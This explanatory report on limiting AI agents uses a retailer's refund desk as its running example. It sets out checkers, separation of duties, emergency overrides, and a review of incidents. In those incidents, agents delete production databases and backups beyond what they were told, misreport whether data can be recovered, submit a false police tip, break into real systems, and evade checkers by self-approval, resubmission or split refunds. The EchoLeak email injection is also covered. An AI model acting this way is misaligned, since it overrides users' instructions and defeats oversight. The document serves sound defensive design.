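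Single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams across the models. When the researchers controlled for the testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 4 points. This is good evidence for their explanation, but not proof, because they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were smaller and the behaviours explained them less well. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, so a good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another.

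Some teams had an approval step much like the one the retailer is considering, in which a reviewer had to accept each piece of work before the coder could finish it. Depending on the team, the reviewers were dedicated agents, the other coders or the manager, and in some versions their instructions included considering the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap. Putting all the agents in a group chat helped with some models but not others.

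Naming a safety lead worked better. The manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed that coder to change anyone's work. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. When the manager also wrote down the safety requirements for everyone at the start, the share rose by 32 points over the ordinary team. The written requirements did not lead the teams to test more, so they seem to have worked differently, by making each coder more cautious. A third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, gave a similar result on the one model with a clear gap. Adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command brought that model's team above the single agent.

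These results count against adding agents in the hope that one of them will notice a problem. Each new agent gives the others another reason to assume somebody else is checking, and if it runs on the same model, it will also tend to miss the same things. *AuthorityLens* would still give a required reviewer full credit.

The case for a separate checker still holds, because every reviewer in the study was a copy of the model under review and had no source of facts of its own. The study also used only Claude models, and it concerned the quality of a jointly written program, not permission for a single act. Its lesson is that a checker needs responsibility for the outcome. The retailer should ask its clerk to make sure that the money reaches the right customer, not just that the form is complete. But the clerk should only be able to approve or refuse, without the safety lead's power to change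 anyone's work.

### Testing for independence

Before relying on a checker, the retailer can list everything the checker reads and who could have influenced each item. For a payout change, the agent wrote the summary and the thief wrote the email, so the list also needs something neither of them controls, such as the result of the clerk's phone call.

The retailer should also find out who built the checker, which its brand name may not reveal. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two. A program or a person differs from the agent more reliably than a second model does. The staff who set up these systems can also repeat their own mistakes. If the team that configured the agent forgot about the spreadsheet that feeds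 the payment system, it will probably forget it again when it writes the gate's rules.

The agent must not influence who checks it or what the checker is told to do. Suppose the retailer has one agent for refunds and another for returns, and lets each approve the other's large payments. The refund agent can send its request with a note explaining why the payment is fine, and the returns agent can do the same. This is the self-approval that *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* warns about. That study did not test agents that collude, so its low rate of successful attacks is not evidence that this arrangement is safe.

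When Claude Code's main agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's classifier receives the main agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so any task handed over looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task at the handover, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user said. An agent may also get a bad request approved by resubmitting it after a refusal. If a checker missed 17% of bad requests and its errors were independent across attempts, a bad request would get through within three attempts 43% of the time. Auto mode stops the agent, or returns the decision to a person, after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The retailer could go further and send any refused payout change straight to the clerk.

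These questions can rule out a bad checker, but only a test will show how many bad requests a plausible checker misses. The retailer can mix bad requests in with the real ones, as Anthropic's researchers did, using test accounts so that no money can be paid out. The clerk may know that there are test requests but should not know which ones they are. The test requests should arrive both early and late in a shift, and some should be convincing.

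Suppose the retailer prepares 200 bad requests and gives all of them separately to the agent and the checker. The agent would carry out 20, the checker would approve 20, and 11 of these are the same. Each has a miss rate of 10%, and both miss 5.5%, so

*r* = (0.055 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

The checker has to see all 200 requests for this calculation, including those the agent refuses. To measure only how much protection the checker adds, the retailer can concentrate on requests that have already fooled the agent. The checker approved 11 of those 20, or 55%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the retailer would need to test about 300 such requests and have the checker approve none of them.

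The requests also have to be new to whoever adjusts the checker. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with artificial requests, it gave Anthropic one set to learn from and withheld another. On the withheld set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If Apollo had shared both sets, nobody could have known whether the classifier had become better at recognising attacks in general or only those particular ones.

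## Keeping delay, blocked work and emergencies in bounds

A checker that catches bad requests will also refuse or delay some good ones. Roles become unmanageable because each new condition can double their number, as when the retailer's 24 roles became 48. Checkers are easier to add, but each one blocks some of the legitimate requests that the others approve.

### Why each veto narrows what can pass

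Political scientists have studied this problem in governments. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, uses the term "veto player" for any person or body whose agreement a change requires. The changes that all of them prefer to the current policy form the winset. If *Aᵢ* is the set of changes that player *i* would accept, the winset for *n* players is

*W* = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *Aₙ*

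Adding a veto player can shrink the set of changes that every player would accept, but cannot enlarge it. Tsebelis's 2002 book, *Veto Players*, argues that policy therefore becomes harder to change as players are added or their preferences move further apart.

Suppose the support team and finance must agree on any change to the agent's $50 refund limit. Support wants $100, finance wants $70, and each prefers whichever limit is closer to the one it wants. Support would accept anything from $50 to $150 and finance anything from $50 to $90, so they can agree on any limit from $50 to $90. Adding a sales director who wants $80 makes no difference, because the director would accept anything from $50 to $110. Adding a fraud manager who wants $55 would lower the highest possible limit to $60, and adding one who wants $40 would prevent any change.

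Tsebelis says the other players "absorb" a player like the sales director, whose preferences lie between theirs, so requiring the director's approval makes little difference. The French president's signature also made little difference when the president and the parliamentary majority were on the same side. When they were opponents, President Mitterrand refused to sign the majority's ordinances, so the majority passed them as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. The retailer's staff might get round a slow approver in a similar way, perhaps by using the spreadsheet that feeds the payment system.

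A veto's usefulness depends on what happens without the change. If a thief asks for a new payout account, the retailer wants to keep the old one. But if a coffee machine arrives broken, a veto leaves the customer without a working machine or their money.

The theory is about players who want different things, but checkers also make mistakes. A second clerk with the same aims as the first would still refuse some good requests the first had approved.

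### The cost in blocked work and time

Suppose an act needs approval from three checkers, each of which wrongly blocks 5% of proper acts. If their mistakes are independent, together they block about 14% of proper acts (1 − 0.95³). For comparison, the sandbox in Jing's experiment blocked 11.1% of ordinary tasks. If all three checkers blocked the same proper acts, the total would be only 5%, but checkers that similar would probably miss the same harmful acts too.

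The table shows a hypothetical case in which the agent proposes 1,000 acts a day, 10 of them harmful, and each checker independently catches 90% of the harmful ones.

| Checkers | Harmful acts that get through each day | Proper acts blocked each day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 50 |
| Two | 0.1 | 97 |
| Three | 0.01 | 141 |

The third checker stops one more harmful action about every 11 days but blocks about 45 more legitimate actions every day. Its benefit is probably smaller if the checkers share some of their errors, as models tend to. The retailer would usually do better to improve the first checker than to add a third.

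Review also takes time. If 5% of the 1,000 acts go to a clerk and each review takes two minutes, the clerk spends 100 minutes a day on them. Reviewing all 1,000 would take more than 33 hours, and people who see that many requests tend to approve nearly all of them, as Claude Code's users did.

Getting the share down to 5% may be difficult. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) applied several approval rules to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The main rule would have required approval for 1,904 of the 8,761 calls in ordinary runs, or 22%. At the retailer's volume, that rate would mean more than seven hours of review a day.

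Requiring a person's approval for only the most severe calls would have produced 1,087 requests, but it would have covered only nine of the 29 successful attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action. The main rule covered all 29, eleven of them only because a visit to a web page counted as a possible leak. The recordings cannot show whether a person would have refused the attacks.

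### Choosing which acts need a second party

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by how reversible they are. By default, an agent may take actions on its own if they have no outside effect. It may also take restorable actions, but must report them. For actions whose effects can be compensated for at a known cost, it must ask first or stay within a pre-approved budget. It must ask every time before taking actions that are hard to recover from, and may never take irreversible actions on its own authority.

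An action is restorable only if the organisation recorded the earlier state and can put it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An "undo" command alone does not ensure this. Restoring a saved copy can also destroy later work. In every test where somebody had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the whole file erased that person's edit.

People can also disagree about the class. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI assistant, only 75 matched the original draft and 67 were higher. Some of the differences were about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it.

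Reversibility alone would send every small refund to a clerk, so the rule also needs to consider size and reach. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) presents GuardedAct, a system for repairing servers that combines reversibility with reach in one score:

*RC* = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

Here *B* measures how much of the system an action could affect, *B*max is the largest *B* among the actions being considered, and *r* runs from 0 for an irreversible action to 1 for one that is easy to undo. An action goes ahead automatically if its score is at least 0.6. A restart has an *r* of 0.1, so it scores 0.73 if its *B* is 30% of *B*max and 0.55 if it is 50%.

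This formula would work badly at the refund desk. Suppose the retailer measured reach by the number of customers affected and compared a payout change with an export of 10,000 customers' records. Even if nobody could reverse the payout change, it would score 0.9999 and go ahead, because it affects only one customer. The retailer should instead treat size and reach as separate reasons for review:

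> The agent needs another party's agreement if an act could cost someone more than $50 and the retailer could not undo it alone, or if the act reaches customers or records outside the ticket. The agent may never change its own policy or log.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, has a rule similar to the last line. Its agents can read freely and edit the user's project files, but they must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, partly because such a write could change their own permissions. The retailer can bar its support agent from changing its own permissions at all, since the agent never needs to.

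The table applies the rule to the ten outcomes and also gives the result if a checker does not respond.

| Outcome | Why | Who decides | If the checker is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer's record | Stays within the ticket | Agent, for the ticket's customer only | No checker |
| Read another region's record | Reaches outside the ticket | Policy gate | Refuse |
| Export records in bulk | Affects many customers | Clerk | Refuse |
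| Email an outside address | Nobody can recall the email | Agent for the address on file, clerk for any other | Refuse |
| Refund up to $50 | Small loss | Agent, to an account already on file | No checker |
| Refund more than $50 | Large loss that may be hard to recover | Clerk | Hold and pass to another clerk |
| Change a payout account | The next payment may be lost | Clerk, after phoning the customer | Refuse and keep the old account |
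| Delete an order | Restorable from a saved copy | Agent, which then notifies a clerk | The deletion stands |
| Alter its own policy | Removes the other limits | Barred | Refuse |
| Edit its log | Hides what happened | Barred | Refuse |

This differs from the earlier divided design in two ways. Emails to new addresses now need a clerk, which makes it harder for the agent to send a customer's record to a stranger. Deletions no longer need a clerk, as long as the retailer keeps a copy and hides the order instead of erasing it. If the retailer cannot do that, deletions should go back to the clerk.

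Most of the agent's work stays under ordinary role and attribute limits. It can read the ticket's records, reply to the customer and make small refunds, with a running total for each order. The gate applies the rule and should send any unclassified act to a person.

The retailer should also write the rule down for everyone. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, found that the freedom given to an agent varied much more between developers than between activities. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what the agent did. Without a log, the retailer would have no way to notice that its small refunds were adding up to a large loss.

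The time estimate depends on which actions the clerk has to review. If 10 of the 50 daily reviews are payout changes that need a ten-minute call, the total rises from 100 minutes to 180.

### When nobody answers

Some systems treat silence as permission. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that for medium-risk actions an agent should notify the user and allow perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. This saves time, but if the retailer used it for payout changes, the thief could write at three in the morning, when nobody is likely to see the notice. Silence should count as permission only when somebody can still reverse the action later, so in the table this rule applies only to deletions.

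*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for applying company rules to agents, either ends a request that times out or puts it on hold. A request to change a payout account can be ended, because the old account usually still works and the customer can ask again. A large refund should stay on hold, since the customer may be owed the money and can't control when the clerk works.

If a hold had no deadline, a slow clerk could in effect refuse refunds without giving a reason. Tsebelis describes how the British House of Lords could stop legislation without a veto by delaying it until an election, after which the government abandoned it. The retailer might pass an unanswered refund to a second clerk after four working hours and to the head of finance after a day, but it should never pay a refund just because nobody has answered.

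A refusal should also cover other ways of reaching the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, distinguishes telling an agent not to read a password file from telling it not to do anything that requires the password. If a clerk refuses an $80 refund, the agent could still pay $40 on the same order under its own limit, so the gate should block all refunds on that order until a clerk reopens it.

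### Emergency powers in constitutions

Governments have long written rules for cases where the ordinary process is too slow. About nine in ten constitutions provide for a state of emergency, which usually suspends some rights and shifts power to the executive. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) compares who can declare an emergency, who can end it, who monitors it and what powers it confers.

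| Provision | Earlier share of constitutions | Share in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The head of state can declare an emergency | 59% (1950) | 81% |
| Another body must approve the declaration | 44% (1950) | 56% |
| The emergency has a time limit, and the legislature must approve any extension | 19% (1979) | 36% |
| Nobody may dissolve the legislature during the emergency | 4% (1979) | 15% |

In the Roman Republic, emergency powers lapsed after six months. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed requiring a larger parliamentary majority for each extension, so that a smaller and smaller minority can end the emergency. Many constitutions set weaker limits. *Permanent Emergency* describes an "exit problem", in which constitutions specify how an emergency begins but let officials renew it indefinitely.

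Governments often use emergency powers. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* identifies 115 of 853 declarations, or 13%, as unlawful. Even a lawful declaration can serve a purpose other than handling the emergency. After a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic in the early 1930s, Rafael Trujillo declared martial law and used the disaster to establish a long dictatorship.

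Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, tested whether emergency powers save lives after natural disasters, using data from up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. After adjusting for the number of people each disaster affected, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. Basic rights also deteriorated more where an emergency was easier to declare. They think the most plausible explanation for the deaths is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

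These results are correlations, and countries with strong emergency powers may differ in other ways that affect how many people die. Earlier studies also disagree about whether emergency provisions go along with better protection of rights. One found less repression where a constitution provided for emergencies, while another found more abuse where the provisions constrained the executive more tightly. The evidence gives reason to doubt that broad powers help, but it does not establish that they cause deaths.

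In another paper, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that countries with stronger vetoes in normal times tend to give the executive stronger emergency powers. A company could likewise end up granting strong emergency powers if it adds so many approvals that its staff demand a way round them.

### Breaking the glass

Hospitals let staff bypass access controls through a procedure called "break the glass", so that a doctor in an emergency does not have to wait for an administrator. According to the AMA's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, staff who want to open a restricted record must enter extra authentication details and give a reason, and compliance staff monitor each use.

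Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues studied such a system at a large hospital in Portugal (*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, 2013). The law allowed only a defined group of specialists to see genetic reports. Other staff saw a warning and could go ahead if they gave a reason. Between May 2009 and December 2012, these other staff tried to open reports 5,608 times. They went ahead 3,071 times (55%) and otherwise gave up after the warning.

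The warning may have prevented many improper accesses, but 91% of all attempts came from people outside the authorised group. Many of those who wrote their own reason said they were treating the patient and had ordered the test. One user entered that reason 124 times. The hospital's list of authorised staff may have left out people who needed the reports for their ordinary work.

Other hospitals had similar problems. A Norwegian study cited in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* found that staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and about 45% of users had done so. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) found that overrides at one hospital were too common to count as exceptions. The log was too large, and the reasons in it too uninformative,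 to audit for misuse.

Automated drug cabinets are a closer parallel to the refund desk, because an override skips a second person's check. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes nurses taking medicines before a pharmacist had verified the order, often without any urgency. Queues and confusion about the rules contributed. If the clerk is slow, an emergency procedure could similarly become the normal way to issue a refund.

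Prompt review can reduce misuse. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 employees at a US medical centre who had opened patients' records without permission. About half received a warning by email the same night. Only 2% of them did it again during the seven-month study, compared with 40% of the others. The study covered only one hospital, but the difference is very large for a measure as simple as an email.

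IT departments keep emergency accounts for times when nobody can log in to fix a system. Microsoft gives the example of an organisation where administrators need approval to activate their powers, but every possible approver is inactive or gone. It recommends keeping at least two emergency accounts that do not depend on the normal login method, testing them every 90 days, and sending an alert and reviewing what happened each time anyone uses one.

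Microsoft also advises that the credentials for these accounts never expire. A NIST control, reproduced in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, requires emergency accounts to shut down automatically after a set time, but NIST's text distinguishes these accounts, which are created during an emergency, from permanent "accounts of last resort". The retailer can apply both ideas by keeping a permanent way to declare an emergency and making any powers granted through it temporary.

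### An override the agent cannot invoke

Suppose a manufacturer recalls the $420 coffee machine and 600 customers ask for refunds on the same day. At two minutes each, the clerk would need 20 hours to review them. The retailer could temporarily let the agent pay these refunds without individual approval, under the following conditions:

- The duty manager declares the emergency and a finance manager confirms it, each with a physical key. The agent has no tool that can do either.
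- The agent may refund only that model, once per order, up to $420 and only to the original card. The total cannot exceed $252,000, enough for 600 refunds.
- The permission lapses after eight hours. The first extension needs a director's agreement, and a second also needs the chief executive's.
- Either manager or the clerk can end the emergency immediately.
- An auditor who took no part in the decision reviews it, and the payments, on the next working day.

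The duty manager should confirm the recall with the manufacturer. Otherwise, a thief could fake an emergency by sending hundreds of false complaints. The agent can report that its queue is growing, but that report should not start the process.

The emergency permission excludes payout changes, since a thief will often claim that a request is urgent. It also gives no access to the agent's policy or log. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, a 2026 design for health records, similarly limits an emergency override to the smallest set of records relevant to the patient's condition.

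One authorised person can tighten the limits, so doing that needs no override. Loosening them takes two keys, so the problem that Microsoft describes could arise if one of the managers is ill. Each manager therefore needs a deputy with a separate key, and the keys should work even when the company's normal login system is down. The retailer can test the keys every 90 days by making a small refund on a test account and checking that the permission lapses on time.

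The auditor should also count how often the managers use the override. If the retailer has several recalls a year, recalls are part of its ordinary business, and the retailer should write a rule for them into the refund policy.

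## Testing the limits against recorded failures

The refund thief and the coffee-machine recall are invented examples, and limits tend to work on the examples they were designed around. Real incidents are a harder test. The table lists six from 2025 and 2026, with a judgment on whether a narrower role, an attribute-based rule or a required second party would have stopped each one.

| Incident | Narrower role | Rule on attributes | Required second party |
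|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a live database (July 2025) | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A Cursor agent deletes PocketOS's database and backups (April 2026) | Only by limiting the key the agent found | Only if the database service applied it | Yes, if the database service required it |
| EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (June 2025) | Not without ending the assistant's main use | Yes, if it covered every way out | Unlikely |
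| Theft through Salesloft Drift's access tokens (August 2025) | Would have reduced the loss | Probably | Yes, if Salesforce required it for bulk exports |
| Claude's false tip to a Philadelphia police site (July 2026) | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Theft of customers' keys from Railway (October 2026) | No | No, but it could have capped the bill | No |

Several answers depend on where the limit applies. For example, an approval step inside the agent's own program can't stop a thief who uses the agent's key without running the agent.

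### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent not to change the code, an instruction programmers call a code freeze. The agent deleted the production database, which the live application uses, anyway. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it himself.

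A narrower role would have been enough to prevent the deletion. An agent writing an application needs a database to experiment on, but not the live one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", and the company began automatically separating development databases from production ones. In the same post, which NDTV reproduced, he mentioned backups that users can restore with one click and a planned mode in which the agent can only discuss changes. These measures limit what the agent can change or make its mistakes easier to undo, but none adds an approver.

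An approval step might also have worked, since Lemkin would presumably have refused a deletion during his code freeze, which was only an instruction to the model. But users of coding agents approve nearly everything, so separate databases are the safer remedy.

The PocketOS case is harder. Smith (2026) reports in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus was doing a routine task for PocketOS when it found a key in the company's code. The agent used the key to reach and delete the production database, and then deleted the backups.

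Narrowing the agent's own role would have made no difference, because the key carried its own permissions. PocketOS could have kept the key out of the code or limited the key's permissions. It could also have used a database service that requires a second person's approval before deleting a production database. Companies delete whole databases so rarely that the approver would have had little reason to grow careless. The approval would have to come before the deletion, because nobody can step in within nine seconds.

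The backups needed separate protection. In the notation for separation of duty, the policy would be

ssod({delete database, delete backups}, 2)

so that no single principal could destroy both. An engineer who listed what the agent could bring about alone would have found the problem only by counting every key the agent could read, as well as its tools.

### A leak and a theft

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's email and documents. Researchers at the security firm Aim Labs found that an outsider could make it leak private data by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* explains that the attack got past several of Microsoft's defences, including a classifier meant to detect injected instructions. Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May,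 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker obtained users' sensitive data this way.

Copilot has to read a user's email and documents to answer questions about them, so a role without that access would defeat its purpose. Willison (2025) attributes the flaw to a combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. A rule like those in SEAgent or the Trust Ratchet could prevent this combination by closing the assistant's outside connections once it has read both private documents and a stranger's text. But the rule would have to cover every way of sending data out. Microsoft was already removing some links from Copilot's answers, and the attack got around that.

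A second party would probably not have helped, because the attack required no action from the user and there was no request to refuse. Microsoft could have added an approval request for every outside address in an answer, but users would soon have learned to approve these without reading them.

Drift, a chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, connected to customers' Salesforce records through access tokens, which let one program use another without a password. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, a thief stole the tokens and used them to export large volumes of data from Salesforce between August 8 and 18, 2025. The theft did not involve fooling a model. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

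Checks inside Drift could not have stopped the thief, who went straight to Salesforce. Limits on the tokens could have helped. A token that let Drift look up only one contact at a time would have made bulk export slow and conspicuous. A rule that accepted the tokens only from Drift's own servers would probably have stopped the thief, unless the thief could also send requests from those servers. Salesforce could also have required an administrator at each customer to approve bulk exports, so the thief would have had to deceive hundreds of administrators.

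### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form there indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police.

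Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of behaviour alongside other cases in which Claude worked around a restriction. Some involved sites run by federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

A tool that could read pages but not submit forms would have prevented the false tip, as would a rule allowing submissions only to test sites. A human reviewer would probably have recognised a false murder tip, but inspecting forms from an endless supply of random pages would have been tedious. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic chose to limit access, cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic is also changing the model's training, which may reduce such behaviour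 but doesn't enforce a limit.

An access limit works only if it is actually enforced. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude connected. An engineer would have found the error by trying to open an outside web page from inside the test.

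### A break-in at the host

Railway runs its customers' software and stores the secrets that software needs, such as keys for paid services. On October 20, 2026, an intruder exploited flaws in Railway's systems and moved from one to another. According to the company's *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), its engineers noticed the intrusion six and a half hours after the first exploit. The intruder decrypted stored secrets from at most 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. TechRadar reports that stolen keys then led to about $740,000 in unauthorised use of AI services (*Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*).

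A customer could have given its agent the narrowest role, with a clerk approving every payment, and still have lost its keys. Stricter access control inside Railway might have slowed the intruder, but a customer has no say in that. The customer can, however, limit the damage in advance by using keys that expire quickly and have a daily spending cap. The retailer's separate refund account, which holds only one day's money, serves the same purpose.

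Limits on an agent also fail when the person who controls it wants the harmful result. Waqas (2026) reports in *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform* that in November 2026 a Railway engineer admitted testing AI agents on Primcloud, a rival host. Primcloud's founder says the agents looked for customers' secrets and scanned its network, though no data was lost. Someone who directs an agent this way can usually also widen its role and approve its requests, so the target has to rely on its own defences.

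### What incident reports cannot show

People can report only the failures they notice. Philadelphia's police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them, 81 days after Claude sent it. Anthropic's scan of about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins during security tests found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic found that one only in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator.

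Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage, so it has an interest in finding cases. The larger problem is that even a complete list would not show how often agents fail, because nobody usually counts the runs that go well.

The incident rate in Anthropic's figures depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Its first scan found one incident per 47,000 transcripts. It later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe or worse, which is one per 2.3 million reviewed transcripts, or one per 120 million of the full set. The retailer could not use any of these rates to predict its own, because many of the transcripts came from work where a break-in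 was never likely.

The total number of runs is known for one recent case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. The testers had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately given it internet access, so the rate is weak evidence of how often an agent handling refunds would do the same.

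Missing totals also make it hard to compare limits. Suppose 1,000 companies use roles alone and 50 also require a second party for risky acts, and 2% of each group has an incident that reaches the news. The news would include 20 incidents at companies with roles alone and one at a company with a second party. The second party would look very effective although it had made no difference.

The incidents that reach the news are probably unusual in other ways too, since a deleted database makes a good story. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* both describe losses of this kind, though both headlines present the facts as unsettled. A refund paid to a thief with a convincing story may be recorded only as ordinary fraud. Roles and boundaries do well in the table partly because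 they work well against accidental deletions, while the payments that most need a clerk to check them by phone may never be reported as agent failures.

Reports can also be wrong about basic facts. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an incident register with AI-generated text, records permanent data loss, but Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced that the rollback had worked. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, describes Cursor as Anthropic's product, although Anthropic only supplied the model. An investigator relying on that report might look for the missing check at the wrong company.

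Finally, anyone who judges what would have helped already knows which act did the harm. A rule against submitting tips about murders is easy to write after Claude has submitted one, but the people who set up the test would have had to think of it beforehand, along with rules for thousands of other forms. A remedy's drawbacks are also harder to see in hindsight, because people who write incident reports have no reason to list the legitimate work that the new rule would have blocked.

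### A test for the retailer's own agent

The retailer can avoid some of these problems by testing its agent directly, since it then knows how many runs it made and can write down the correct result before each one. It should use a copy of its systems, with test accounts and no real money.

**1. Replay the incidents.** Each case has an equivalent at the support desk.

| Incident | Replay | Result that passes |
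|---|---|---|
| Replit | Tell the agent to change no orders, then give it a ticket that asks for a deletion | A clerk can restore anything the agent deleted |
| PocketOS | Leave a decoy key in an order note | The key opens nothing, and any use of it alerts the auditor |
| EchoLeak | Send an email with a hidden request for another customer's address | Nothing about that customer leaves the system |
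| Drift | Try the agent's keys from an unfamiliar computer | Every service refuses them |
| False tip | Link a ticket to a form on an outside test site | The site receives no submission |
| Railway | Assume that a thief has every key | Staff can cancel all the keys quickly, and spending caps hold until they do |

The agent may behave differently each time, so a single run is weak evidence. If it failed in 21% of runs, as Mythos 5 did in the institute's test, testers would miss the problem about 10% of the time with ten runs and about 1% with 20.

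**2. Seeding forbidden requests.** The retailer should mix in requests for every outcome the agent must not bring about alone, much as it would when testing a checker. Some should try indirect routes, such as the customer spreadsheet or a large refund split into small parts. The auditor should judge the result from the payment and database records, because an agent's own account can be wrong, like the one Lemkin received about his backups.

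**3. Rechecking after every new tool.** Suppose the retailer lets the agent send gift cards as apologies. If nobody sets a limit, the agent can give away $500 without involving a clerk, even though its refund permissions have not changed. The retailer should therefore recheck who can bring about each outcome alone, and do the same after adding a key or a shared folder. A new model with the same tools can bring about the same outcomes alone, but it may use the tools differently, so the retailer should repeat the replays and the seeded requests.

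**4. The retailer should record proper work that the limits block.** It can rerun 500 closed tickets that its staff handled correctly and note each refusal, the limit that caused it and the delay for the customer. If one limit blocks 25 of these tickets and has never stopped a seeded request that the other limits would have allowed, the retailer should consider loosening it, which requires two signatures.
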